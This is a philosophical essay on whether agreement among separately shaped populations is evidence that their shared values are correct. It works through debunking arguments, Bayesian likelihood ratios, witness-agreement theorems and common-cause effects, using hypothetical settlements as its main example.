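# Whether agreement among independently shaped populations is evidence for their values

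## Why deliberate shaping casts doubt on a population's values

A debunking argument casts doubt on a belief or value on the grounds that the process that produced it did not depend on whether it is correct. Philosophers have mostly applied such arguments to the moral beliefs of humanity as a whole, which they trace to natural selection, emotion or culture. The reasoning applies equally to any shaped population, meaning a group of people or AI systems whose values came largely from a designer, a culture, natural selection or a training process. Such a population may approve of its way of life only because the shaping succeeded. It is less clear what to think when several separately shaped populations approve of the same thing.

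Imagine three settlements, one on an island, one in a mountain valley and one in a desert, with no contact between them. A different designer founded each one and chose the stories, schooling, rewards and rituals its children grow up with. All three come to endorse the same way of life: they hold property in common, raise children together, work short days and give nobody lasting authority over anyone else. Let H be the hypothesis that this way of life is good by a standard that does not depend on whether the settlers endorse it.

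H does not presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Antirealists deny this, but they can still allow that people get particular values wrong. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes one such view, on which a person's reasons depend on what she would judge after full reflection, which may differ from what she judges now. The standard in H could be the realist's or what the rest of humanity would value on reflection. The settlers' approval can be evidence that the life is good unless that approval is itself what makes it good.

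### The argument against one settlement's endorsement

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) gives the example of a capricious hypnotist who implants someone's moral beliefs. This origin would debunk the beliefs, because the hypnotist's whims have no connection with what is right.

Street's evolutionary version starts from values that nearly everyone shares, such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers and that people should return favours. The reverse judgements are conceivable, but hardly anyone holds them. Natural selection explains why, since creatures that attacked their young and rewarded their enemies left few descendants. Street then poses a dilemma for realists, who believe in objective values. If selection had no relation to those values, most human value judgements are probably mistaken. If realists say instead that selection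 favoured ancestors who could grasp the objective values, they are offering a scientific hypothesis. Street thinks it is a bad one, because the behaviour that the judgements led to explains why they spread, whether or not they were true. Street concludes that we should reject realism but can keep the values.

Joyce, the other leading evolutionary debunker, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes his example of a man who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that somebody once slipped him a pill that produces exactly this belief. Joyce says the discovery puts the belief "on the dubious list" without showing it to be false. He thinks moral judgement is in the same position, because it evolved to strengthen cooperation and we can tell its whole history without supposing that any moral judgement is true.

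Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, sets out the evolutionary argument in steps, which carry over to the island with little change:

1. The designer shaped the islanders' values.
2. The designer was aiming at something other than a good way of life, say a settlement that would be quiet and cheap to run.
3. The ways of life that are good and the ways of life that are quiet and cheap to run come apart.
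4. So the islanders' approval reflects a process that aimed neither at what is good nor at anything that reliably goes with it.
5. Approval with such a source is likely to be mistaken.

The third step matters because shaping beliefs for something other than truth makes them less reliable only where useful beliefs and true ones differ. Natural selection shaped beliefs about cliffs and tigers according to their effect on survival, not their truth, but false beliefs about these dangers get people killed, so the useful beliefs are largely the true ones.

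Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that we can't infer that the islanders' way of life is good from their approval of it. It does not show that they live badly. The man who took the pill is right that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but he has no grounds for believing it. Vavova uses "mistaken" broadly enough to cover a belief held for bad reasons. Huemer, who thinks the worldwide spread of liberal values counts against the debunkers, makes the related point that debunking could never show that there are no moral facts. The designer wanted a quiet settlement and may still have produced an excellent one. Any other evidence for H, such as the islanders' health or the way they treat strangers, keeps whatever force it had.

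### What an endorsement is worth

Probability theory can measure how much evidence a debunking story removes. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and a ratio of 1 means no evidence. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats a moral intuition like a medical test result, with a true positive rate and a false positive rate. If people have the intuition with probability 0.9 when the moral claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the ratio is 9, and confidence in the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A debunking story changes the two rates. If a hypnotist would have implanted the intuition whether or not the claim was true, the rates are equal and confidence returns to 0.5.

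For the islanders, two quantities fix the ratio. One is the chance, t, that their shaping was truth-tracking, in the sense that it tends to produce a value when the value is correct and not otherwise. The other is the background rate, b, which is the chance that a population would endorse the value if its shaping paid no heed to whether the value is correct. Suppose for simplicity that a truth-tracking process leads to endorsement exactly when H is true. Then the islanders endorse their way of life with probability t + (1 − t)b if H is true and (1 − t)b if H is false, and the likelihood ratio is

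1 + t / ((1 − t)b).

If t is 0.1 and an indifferent process is equally likely to settle on any of twenty ways of life, b is 0.05 and the ratio is about 3.2. An outsider who began at 0.5 should then move to about 0.76. With the same t but a b of 0.9, the ratio is only about 1.12 and the outsider should move to 0.53.

Debunking can be strong or modest. Strong debunking is the claim that the shaping certainly does not track the truth. In the formula, t is then 0 and the ratio is 1 whatever the background rate, so the endorsement carries no weight. Modest debunking is the claim that the shaping probably does not track the truth. In that case t is small but above 0, and the endorsement keeps some weight, perhaps very little.

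Strong debunking requires more than a complete causal explanation that leaves out goodness. Sinclair's example is a person who judges an act of torture wrong partly because it causes unwanted agony. An evolved moral capacity and the agony together explain the judgement without reference to wrongness. But if the agony makes the act wrong, the judgement still responds to wrongness, because it would have been different had the act been harmless. Similarly, a designer who wanted healthy settlers and never thought about the good life may still have given them values connected to it, since health is part of living well on most accounts. An outsider will seldom know enough about a designer to rule out every such link. The hypnotist case is strong debunking because the absence of such links is stipulated, but for real populations the evidence can usually support only the modest version.

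### How far confidence should fall

The origin of a belief is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears on a person's ability to judge a matter and not directly on the matter itself. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, gives the example of a prank in which a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee, and that it made half the subjects in trials hallucinate geese. On the way home Alex sees three geese in a field. He cannot reasonably argue that he is seeing geese and therefore is not hallucinating. Koon uses such cases to support an independence requirement, under which nobody may defend a faculty with its own outputs once there is evidence against it. Islanders violate this requirement if they respond to the story of their upbringing by saying that the designer obviously chose well, since the life is so good.

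In another of Koon's examples, explorers find a planet whose inhabitants feel a duty to keep out of certain regions and have elaborate ethical theories about it. The explorers work out that those regions once held radioactive thorium, which damaged reproductive cells, and that selection gave the inhabitants an aversion they experience as an obligation. The thorium has long since decayed to lead. Koon thinks the inhabitants can no longer justifiably believe in the duty once they hear this. Their agreement doesn't justify the belief, because a single process gave the whole species the same intuition.

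Koon follows calibrationism, the view that evidence about one's own reliability should govern how confident one is, and concludes that people in this position should give up the belief and become agnostic. Koon openly simplifies by treating belief as all-or-nothing. The goose case looks a little different when belief comes in degrees. Suppose the drug, when it works, always makes Alex see geese in that field. He is then certain to see geese if they are there and has a 0.5 probability of seeing them if they are not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If geese are rare in the area, he still should not believe they are there, but what he saw is some evidence that they are. Yeo argues more generally that a debunker can justifiably say that confidence should fall by some amount, but not that it should fall below some fixed level.

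The argument depends on a disputed independence requirement, which Koon considers its least secure part. Koon mentions a rival view, Thomas Kelly's, that drops this requirement and weighs all the evidence together. Koon argues that even on Kelly's view, evidence of unreliability will often defeat a belief.

### Vavova's dilemma and the debunker's reply

Vavova sets out the debunker's argument but denies that it leads to general moral scepticism. She objects to the premise that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones, because nobody can know this without knowing something about which moral beliefs are true. If the debate allows such knowledge, people can start from a claim as modest as "pain is bad", observe that evolution inclined them to believe it, and use it to correct their other beliefs. If the debate allows no moral assumptions, then for all anyone can tell, morality might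 be about exactly what evolution favoured, and the debunker has no evidence of error.

One could object that some methods are plainly bad whatever the subject. A person who draws the name of the nineteenth US president out of a hat can see that the answer is probably wrong without knowing any history. Vavova replies that this person does know something relevant: that nothing connects the slip of paper with who held the office.

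Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunker with cases in which people learn that they are unreliable about a subject they know nothing about. In an example from the earlier paper, a physicist hands Pete a clicking box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, though he has no idea what the fields are or whether they exist. The 2024 paper adds a case of deliberate shaping, in which aliens implant moral instincts in every human at birth to make people pliable. It also compares evolution to roulette. If each pocket of the wheel stands for a different set of moral beliefs, and the sets largely contradict one another, then most of the sets must be largely false, whatever the truth about morality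 is. Koon argues that small changes in the past could have given humans other instincts, and cites the theory that chimpanzees became more violent than bonobos because they had to compete with gorillas for food.

The metronome argument is more persuasive here than the roulette argument, which requires options that exclude each other. Moral codes often exclude each other, but several quite different ways of life might all be good, so one picked arbitrarily could still be good.

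Vavova's dilemma has less force for the settlements anyway. She targets an argument that casts doubt on every moral belief at once, but an outsider judging the island can rely on moral beliefs that the island's designer did not shape. She also claims only that people have no reason to think their moral beliefs are mistaken, which she distinguishes from having a reason to think them correct. Citing the islanders' approval as evidence for H requires a reason to think their moral beliefs are correct.

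### What a designer changes

Evolutionary debunkers have to defend a speculative history, and Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt that they can. On Joyce's account, for instance, we should expect a distinct moral sense to appear early in life and in every culture. But Levy and Levy cite studies in which Indians treated matters of food and clothing as moral while Americans treated them as convention, and others in which children learned to distinguish morality from convention only in their late teens. This difficulty mostly disappears when the designer is known, because the founding documents and the school curriculum would show who shaped the islanders and why.

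Natural selection favoured approving attitudes only so far as they led to behaviour that left more descendants, but a designer can also aim at the approval itself. The designer can try a curriculum, ask the children whether they are glad to live as they do, and revise the lessons until nearly all of them say yes. The children will then say yes whether or not H is true. This pushes the background rate towards 1, even for a way of life that hardly any undirected process would have led people to endorse. In the example above, raising b from 0.05 to 0.9 removed most of the endorsement's weight as evidence, even though the chance of truth-tracking stayed the same.

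A designer may have chosen the way of life because, after long study, it seemed the best one, and that raises t. But the evidence for H is then the designer's judgement. The islanders' approval only reflects that judgement, since they would have approved just as warmly of the designer's second choice.

The islanders' own reasoning could give some further reason to trust their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes a realist reply to Street, which holds that people can reason their way past the dispositions evolution gave them, as they have in physics and mathematics. Street answers that evolution has also contaminated the tools of reflection. That dispute is hard to resolve for the human species, but for a settlement it is partly a factual question of whether the children could read books from outside, hear the case against their way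 of life, and leave. A designer who allowed all this without being able to foresee the result left more room for the children's reasoning to track the truth than one who vetted every lesson.

So the islanders' approval alone is weak evidence for H at best, and the same is true of the valley's and the desert's. On Koon's argument, a suspect faculty can be trusted again if another source corroborates it, but that source must be free of similar doubts, and neither of the other settlements is. However, different designers with different aims shaped the three settlements, and the island's designer did not influence what the valley or the desert came to value. If the debunking is strong, a theorem about witnesses with no credibility of their own applies, and if it is modest, each settlement's approval is a little evidence on its own. This leaves open whether the three together are stronger evidence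 than any one of them.

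## When agreement among doubtful witnesses is evidence

Epistemologists know the question about the three settlements as one about testimony, in which several untrustworthy witnesses tell the same story without having spoken to one another. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if each report alone supports it only slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he reasoned that a false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one by chance. He compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a huge lot several times in a row.

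Lewis added the condition that each report must have some individual credibility, meaning the support that one witness or population gives a claim on its own. Without that, he thought, no amount of agreement would help. Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, rejected the condition in 1985. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, not by a foundation of beliefs that are credible by themselves. He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. BonJour extends the claim even to known habitual liars in a passage that Roche quotes in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*.

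Strong debunking leaves each population with no individual credibility. Their agreement can still be evidence for their values if BonJour is right, but not if Lewis is.

### Unreliable witnesses and uninformative ones

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in "no credibility". In Roche's example, a crime has ten suspects, including Smith, each with a 0.1 probability of being guilty. Suppose a witness is equally likely to be honest and name the culprit, or to lie and name one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If he names Smith, the probability of Smith's guilt rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If a second witness of the same kind independently names Smith, it rises to 0.9.

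The first report makes Smith's guilt five times more probable, so the witness has individual credibility in Lewis's sense. But Smith is still as likely to be innocent as guilty, so it is natural to call the witness unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Roche's suggestion that BonJour meant only witnesses like this one, whose report leaves a claim with a probability of 0.5. BonJour would be correct on this reading, though the encyclopedia expresses doubt that it is the most charitable one.

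He would also be correct about many witnesses who are usually wrong. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, van Cleve compares two formulas for the probability that agreeing witnesses are right. George Boole's formula assumes only two possible answers. If two witnesses are each right 10 percent of the time and agree, the probability that they are right falls to about 0.01. Huemer, the critic of debunking, devised a formula for questions with more possible answers. If two witnesses are each right 30 percent of the time and pick the same one of ten answers, the probability that they are right is 0.62. With a hundred possible answers, the formula gives about 0.95, although van Cleve prints 0.86. Agreement helps as long as each witness does better than random guessing, which with ten answers means being right more than one time in ten.

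So a report can be evidence for a claim even if it is more likely false than true. The hard case is a report that doesn't change the claim's probability.

### The proof that worthless witnesses stay worthless

Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right about this case, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related things. Both proofs use a precise notion of independence. Two endorsements are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one population's endorsement does not change the probability of the other's. If E1 and E2 are the endorsements of H by two populations, this means

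P(E2 | E1, H) = P(E2 | H) and P(E2 | E1, not-H) = P(E2 | not-H).

This does not require the endorsements to be statistically unrelated. Olsson imagines two witnesses to a robbery who have never communicated. Peter says that the suspect is a professional criminal, and Helen says that he owns a gun. If both are partly reliable, Peter's statement makes it more likely that the suspect is a criminal, and therefore that he owns a gun and that Helen will say so. The statements are still conditionally independent, because they are connected only through the facts about the suspect.

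For two populations that endorse the same H, the proof goes as follows.

1. The first endorsement has no individual credibility, so P(H | E1) = P(H). Bayes' theorem says that P(H | E1) = P(H) × P(E1 | H) / P(E1), so P(E1 | H) must equal P(E1).
2. P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | H) and P(E1 | not-H). If one of these equals the average, so does the other. The first population is therefore equally likely to endorse H whether H is true or false. Call this probability e1, and call the corresponding probability for the second population e2.
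3. By conditional independence, the probability that both endorse H if H is true is e1 × e2.
4. By conditional independence again, the probability that both endorse H if H is false is also e1 × e2.
5. The likelihood ratio of the joint endorsement is therefore 1, and P(H | E1, E2) = P(H).

A third population multiplies both probabilities by the same number again, so the result holds for any number of populations.

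The example of the ten suspects shows why BonJour's argument seems plausible anyway. Roche credits Shogenji and Olsson with observing that, in a case like this, a witness with no individual credibility must be nine times as likely to be a liar as to be honest. Suppose each witness is honest with probability 0.1 and a liar with probability 0.9. Both members of a pair are honest 1 percent of the time, and both are liars 81 percent of the time. Honest pairs always agree, while lying pairs agree only one time in nine. As a result, 10 percent of agreeing pairs are honest, compared with 1 percent of all pairs, so agreement does favour honesty, as BonJour said. But the other 90 percent of agreeing pairs are liars, and the probability that Smith did it is still 0.1.

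If the witnesses have some credibility, conditional independence lets us multiply their likelihood ratios. In the earlier example with a truth-tracking chance of 0.1 and a background rate of 0.05, one settlement's endorsement had a ratio of about 3.2. Three such endorsements have a joint ratio of about 33, enough to raise an outsider's probability from 0.5 to 0.97. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, conclude that Lewis was essentially right that agreement supports a story only if the witnesses have some credibility. They also find that his more optimistic claim, that agreement then makes the story probable enough to rely on, depends on the Principle of Indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one.

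### Huemer's weaker condition

Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism. Huemer (2007), in *Weak Bayesian coherentism*, derived a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can support a claim by agreeing. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, explains that the point of requiring independence was to exclude cases like that of a witness who finds out what another will say and repeats it. A weaker condition also excludes them:

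P(E2 | E1, H) > P(E2 | E1, not-H).

In words, if the first population endorses H, the second is more likely to endorse it too if H is true than if H is false. When the first endorsement has no credibility of its own, it is equally likely whether H is true or false, so whether the pair is evidence depends only on the second endorsement.

Suppose the two witnesses against Smith are brothers from a family in which either everyone is honest, with probability 0.1, or everyone lies, with probability 0.9. Lying brothers choose separately whom to accuse. One brother's accusation still leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1, but if both brothers name him, it rises to 0.5. No pair now combines an honest witness with a liar, so honest pairs make up 10 percent of all pairs instead of 1 percent, and half of the pairs that agree are honest. Conditional independence fails because one brother's honesty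 guarantees the other's.

Lewis's own definition of independence allowed for such cases. Olsson points out that Lewis required only that one report not make another more likely if the story is false, and did not consider what happens if the story is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ironic that this weaker definition is compatible with BonJour's position.

Huemer's condition implies that if neither endorsement has any individual credibility, H is also confirmed when both populations fail to endorse it. The probability that neither endorses H is 1 − P(E1) − P(E2) + P(E1 & E2). Only the last term can depend on whether H is true, so if joint endorsement is more probable under H, joint failure to endorse is too. This makes some sense in the case of the brothers. If neither of them names Smith, the probability of his guilt rises slightly, to 0.11, because liars never name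 the guilty man. But a coherentist would not want to say in general that a claim gains support when nobody asserts it.

Huemer answers by redefining what it means for a single source to lack credibility. He now requires that the probability of H stay the same when one population endorses it and the other does not: P(H | E1, not-E2) = P(H), and the same with the populations exchanged. Joint endorsement can then confirm H without joint silence doing so. However, this brings back individual credibility in the ordinary sense. Someone who has heard only from the island does not know whether the valley agrees. If it does, H is more probable than before, and if it does not, H is as probable as before, so on average the island's endorsement alone raises the probability of H. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, therefore describes the repair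 as giving up both conditional independence and the absence of individual credibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the repair saves coherentism by separating it from how people normally apply probability theory. It adds that a critic could call the defence incomplete, because Huemer showed only that his new conditions are compatible with agreement being evidence, not that they imply it. The implication is easy to show. If a single endorsement is equally probable whether or not H is true, and the second population is more likely to join the first if H is true, then joint endorsement is more probable if H is true, which makes it evidence for H.

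McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, thinks Huemer's repair was unnecessary because the problem it addressed was no threat to coherentism. Coherentists deny that any belief is justified without help from other beliefs, but they can accept that one proposition supports another, as "all the balls in this bag have even numbers" supports "the next ball will not be a three".

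The outcome of that debate doesn't affect the settlements, since an outsider observes what the settlers endorse and asks how much it supports H. Huemer's condition is still useful because it identifies populations whose reliability is linked as an exception to the theorem. But the exception doesn't help populations under strong debunking. Each brother's accusation is worthless on its own because the chance that he is honest and the chance that he is lying cancel out, though both honest and lying accusations depend on who is guilty. If a hypnotist's whims fixed the values of both populations, those values would not depend on H, so their joint endorsement would be equally probable whether H is true or false.

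### Agreement on incidental details

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2013, printed in *Synthese* in 2014) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Police rely on something similar when they ask witnesses what a robber was carrying.

In another version of the ten-suspect case, each witness is again honest with probability 0.1 and otherwise lies, but this time independently of the other. Each also names one of twenty objects the culprit might have been carrying. Honest witnesses report the real object, and liars pick one at random. If one witness says that Smith did it and was carrying a birdcage, the probability of Smith's guilt stays at 0.1. If both witnesses name Smith but mention different objects, at least one is lying. The other must be lying too, because an honest witness would not name the same man as a liar.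 If both mention Smith and the birdcage, the likelihood ratio for his guilt is 20, because two honest witnesses always report the same object and two liars do so only one time in twenty. The probability of his guilt then rises to 0.69.

The witnesses in this example have some credibility about the birdcage. One report does not change the probability that Smith is guilty, but it raises the probability that the culprit had a birdcage from 0.05 to about 0.15. This credibility makes the match between their reports informative about Smith. Populations whose shaping responded to nothing real would have no such credibility, and their agreement on details would be a coincidence or the result of some influence on both.

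### Poston's defence without probabilities

Poston tries to save BonJour's claim by using ECHO, the philosopher Paul Thagard's model of explanatory coherence, instead of probability theory. In ECHO, we decide what to accept by scoring how well a set of statements fits together. In Poston's version, accepting both an explanation and what it explains earns a point, and so does accepting one of two rival hypotheses while rejecting the other. Hypotheses that jointly explain something also support each other.

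A single witness may be reliable and telling the truth, or she may be misleading us. Both hypotheses explain her report and score 2 points each, so the report doesn't favor either one. With two witnesses, there are two more facts to explain, that their reports match and that nobody has observed any contact between them. The best combination of hypotheses is that both witnesses are truthful and independent, which scores 12 points. Poston concludes that agreement can support a claim even though a single report can't.

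The margin is small, since by the same count the combination in which both witnesses mislead us and collude earns 11 points. It loses only because collusion does not explain the lack of observed contact. Poston's model also assumes that misleading witnesses can explain the match only by colluding. A debunker would explain the settlers' agreement by proposing that designers who never met each taught people to approve of their lives. If we add this explanation to the model, the combination of misleading and independent witnesses also earns 12 points, and the settlers' agreement no longer favours truth.

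The probabilistic model allows us to learn about witnesses' reliability from their agreement. Poston thinks the theorem fails to allow for this, because it keeps individual credibility at zero even after agreement gives us a reason to trust the witnesses more. But with the independent witnesses, agreement raised the probability that both were honest from 0.01 to 0.1, though it was no evidence about Smith. With the brothers, it raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and was good evidence against him. The cases differ in whether one witness's honesty is connected to the other's, which the ECHO model does not represent.

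Poston accepts the theorem's conclusion in one case. Tim and Tam each flip a fair coin to decide what to report, and both report that an event happened. Their agreement is no evidence of the event, and ECHO does not count it as evidence, because nothing in the story allows either of them to be telling the truth. Strongly debunked populations are like Tim and Tam, except that their coins may be heavily weighted towards approval.

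### How modest debunking adds up

Under modest debunking, one population's endorsement has the likelihood ratio given earlier, 1 + t / ((1 − t)b), where t is the chance of truth-tracking shaping and b is the background rate. Suppose t is 0.05. If b is 0.01, the ratio is about 6.3, which is substantial evidence even though the source has a 95 percent chance of being unresponsive to the truth. If b is 0.9, the ratio is only 1.06. If the populations are conditionally independent, each with a separate chance of truth-tracking, ten agreeing populations with a background rate of 0.9 have a joint ratio of only about 1.8, which moves an outsider from 0.5 to 0.64. It would take thirty-three of them to match a single population with a background rate of 0.01.

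This affects what an outsider should ask the settlers. Their general approval of their way of life probably has a high background rate, since a designer can aim at approval itself. Suppose all three settlements come to believe that anyone who injures another person should spend a year working beside the victim. None of the designers planned this or taught anything about it, and there are many other ways to deal with injuries, so the background rate might be 0.01. The three settlements' agreement would then have a joint ratio of about 246 in favour of the rule, compared with 1.19 at a background rate of 0.9.

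In a similar comparison from Olsson, two witnesses who both say that Steve committed a robbery agree more strikingly than two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David, although both pairs agree completely. Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, argues that we should separate the effect of specificity from the effect of agreement. The model does this because specificity enters only through the background rate. A specific value usually has a low background rate, unless designers aimed at it. If all three designers copied a detailed daily ritual from the same manual, the ritual would be as specific as the rule about injuries, but agreement on it would be almost no evidence.

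Specific claims also have the disadvantage of starting at a lower probability. If only one of a hundred possible rules about injuries can be right, a given rule starts at 0.01. One settlement's endorsement raises it to 0.06, two raise it to 0.28 and three to 0.71. If several of the rules could be good, the starting probability is higher. An outsider should also choose which values to compare before looking at the answers. Among thousands of specific values, a few will match by chance, and these will look striking to someone who searched for them.

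An outsider can also learn something about the settlers' other values from their agreement on an unplanned value. If the rule about injuries is right, the probability that a settlement endorsing it had truth-tracking shaping on that subject rises from 0.05 to about 0.84. Shaping that tracked the truth about injuries may also have tracked it about the rest of life, for instance because the designer encouraged open argument. To the extent that it did, the settlers' approval of their whole way of life deserves more weight than the formula gives it when t is 0.05.

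### Separate and shared reliability

So far each population has had its own chance of truth-tracking. Suppose instead that reliability is shared, like the brothers' honesty. With probability t the shaping of all ten populations tracks the truth, and otherwise none of it does and each population separately endorses H at the background rate. The joint ratio for ten populations is then 1 + t / ((1 − t)b¹⁰). With t at 0.05, the results are:

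| Background rate | One population | Ten, separate reliability | Ten, shared reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 54.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 1.15 |

Shared reliability makes agreement about twenty times stronger as evidence when the background rate is 0.5 and weaker when it is 0.9.

At a background rate of 0.5, ten populations that ignore the truth will all endorse H only about once in a thousand times. If reliability is shared and H is true, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten track the truth and therefore agree, which explains their agreement much better than luck does. If reliability is separate, the chance that all ten track the truth is 0.05 to the tenth power, which is negligible. Most of the ten would then probably endorse H by luck even if it is true, so their agreement would be surprising whether H is true or false.

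At a background rate of 0.9, ten populations whose shaping does not track the truth will all endorse H about 35 percent of the time, so the agreement needs little explanation. The absence of dissent is still informative, because a population whose shaping tracks the truth will not endorse H if H is false. With separate reliability, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten is such a population, so unanimity is some evidence that H is true. With shared reliability, that chance is only 5 percent, so unanimity is weaker evidence.

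For the same reason, dissent is much stronger evidence than approval when approval is common. With separate reliability and a background rate of 0.9, one population's refusal to endorse H has a likelihood ratio of about 0.66 and outweighs seven endorsements. Settlements that do not approve of their lives may have broken up or never been asked, and an outsider who hears only from the others will overestimate the evidence for H.

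Adding more populations eventually reverses the order again. At a background rate of 0.9, shared and separate reliability give about the same ratio for sixty populations. With more than sixty, shared reliability gives the higher ratio, because even very approving populations would be unlikely to agree unanimously by luck. This assumes that populations with unreliable shaping still endorse H independently of one another. If a common cause makes them all endorse it, additional populations stop strengthening the evidence.

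The three settlements probably have both kinds of reliability. Whether the designer let people read outside books and leave is a separate fact about each settlement, but all three depend equally on whether human beings can discover what is good by reflecting on it, and Street's doubts about the tools of reflection apply to them all. If an outsider mainly doubts human reflection in general, three contented settlements should do little to remove that doubt, because contentment is common anyway. Three settlements that independently arrived at the same unplanned rule would do much more to remove it.

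## How shared influences limit what agreement can show

We calculated a joint likelihood ratio of about 33 by assuming that the three settlements' endorsements were conditionally independent. The lack of contact between the island, the valley and the desert does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of contact. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but the votes can still be correlated if the voters saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot room.

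In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to one another. The economists all read the same published figures. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most will wrongly predict growth. They may also share a mistaken theory, or all have headaches because of the weather. So even someone who already knows that a recession is coming, on learning that one economist got it wrong, should think the others more likely to have got it wrong too.

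The figures, the theory and the weather are common causes, meaning shared influences that lead several people or populations to endorse the same thing without copying one another. According to a principle the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956, correlated things that don't affect one another have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold all of these causes fixed.

### How separate settlements can be connected

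The simplest connection between settlements is copying, which can happen without the settlers' knowledge if, for example, the valley's designer used the island's curriculum. With a truth-tracking chance of 0.1 and a background rate of 0.05, the valley's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 if it is independent of the island's. The ratio falls to 1.6 if there is a 10 percent chance that the valley copied whatever the island endorsed, and to 1.1 if the chance is 50 percent. Copying weakens the evidence less when the copiers are selective. If people in the valley had heard of many ways of life and adopted the island's after comparing them, their choice reflects some judgement of their own. Anthropologists who count societies with the same custom face what they call Galton's problem, which is that the societies may have copied the custom or inherited it from a common ancestor.

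The designers could also have learned from the same tradition. Suppose they never met, but all studied a utopian author who recommended common property and short working days. (AI models from different developers may agree for a similar reason, because the developers trained them on much of the same text.) If the designers followed the author faithfully, the three settlements are no more evidence for H than the author's recommendation was, though that recommendation may still be some evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish common causes that carry evidence about the correct answer, such as a fingerprint that every juror sees, from those that don't, such as the temperature of the jury room. The recommendation would be more like the fingerprint if it came from years of studying communities, and more like the temperature if it came only from a dislike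 of getting up early. Either way, an outsider who treats the settlements as three separate sources counts the author's recommendation three times.

Designers with nothing in common intellectually may still share an interest. Contented people are easier to govern, so each designer has a reason to teach approval. This explains why each population approves of its own life, but not why the three lives are alike. The designers may have separately found that a life with common property and short days is the easiest one to make people approve of. The agreement would then be good evidence about which lives people readily approve of, but it would support H only if those lives also tend to be good. An outsider could easily overlook this shared interest, because it would not appear in the designers' letters or libraries.

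Finally, a selection filter may have removed the settlements that disagreed. Suppose that sixty settlements tried this way of life, and that each one broke up unless its people came to endorse it. An outsider who visits the survivors will find approval everywhere, whether or not H is true, so the approval is not evidence for H. The number of survivors is evidence, however. With the same truth-tracking chance and background rate as before, we should expect about nine survivors if H is true and about three if it is false. If there are exactly three, the evidence favours H being false by about 16 to 1. An outsider who didn't know about the other fifty-seven settlements would have calculated a ratio of 33 to 1 in favour of H.

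A filter can even connect things that have no common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe two agents who each watch a different suspect. The suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon, and their movements are independent of each other. But if we know that they did not meet, and that one agent believed they would, we can infer that her suspect went out and the other stayed at home. Similarly, a travel writer might look at hundreds of unconnected settlements and write about three because they happen to agree. Her readers would be wrong to treat that agreement as surprising.

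### The ceiling on unanimous agreement

Let c be the probability that a common cause makes every population endorse the value whether or not H is true. This limits the likelihood ratio of their agreement:

1. If H is false, the probability that all the populations endorse the value is at least c.
2. If H is true, that probability is at most 1.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/c.

If c is 0.2, the ratio can't exceed 5, however many populations agree. An outsider who initially gives H a probability of 0.1 starts with odds of 1 to 9. Agreement can raise those odds to at most 5 to 9, so the probability stays below about 0.36. Small risks of a common cause also add up. If each of four separate influences has a 5 percent chance of guaranteeing agreement, c is about 0.19.

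The ratio usually falls well short of 1/c, which assumes that the populations would be certain to agree if H were true. Let g be the probability that they would all endorse the value if H were true and no common cause were at work. Then the ratio is at most

1 + (1 − c)g / c.

This equals 1/c only if g is 1. Each of the three settlements has a 0.145 probability of endorsing its way of life if H is true, so with separate reliability g is 0.145³, or about 0.003. Even a small chance of a common cause then removes most of the evidence:

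| Chance of a common cause (c) | Ratio for one settlement | Ratio for three settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.01 |

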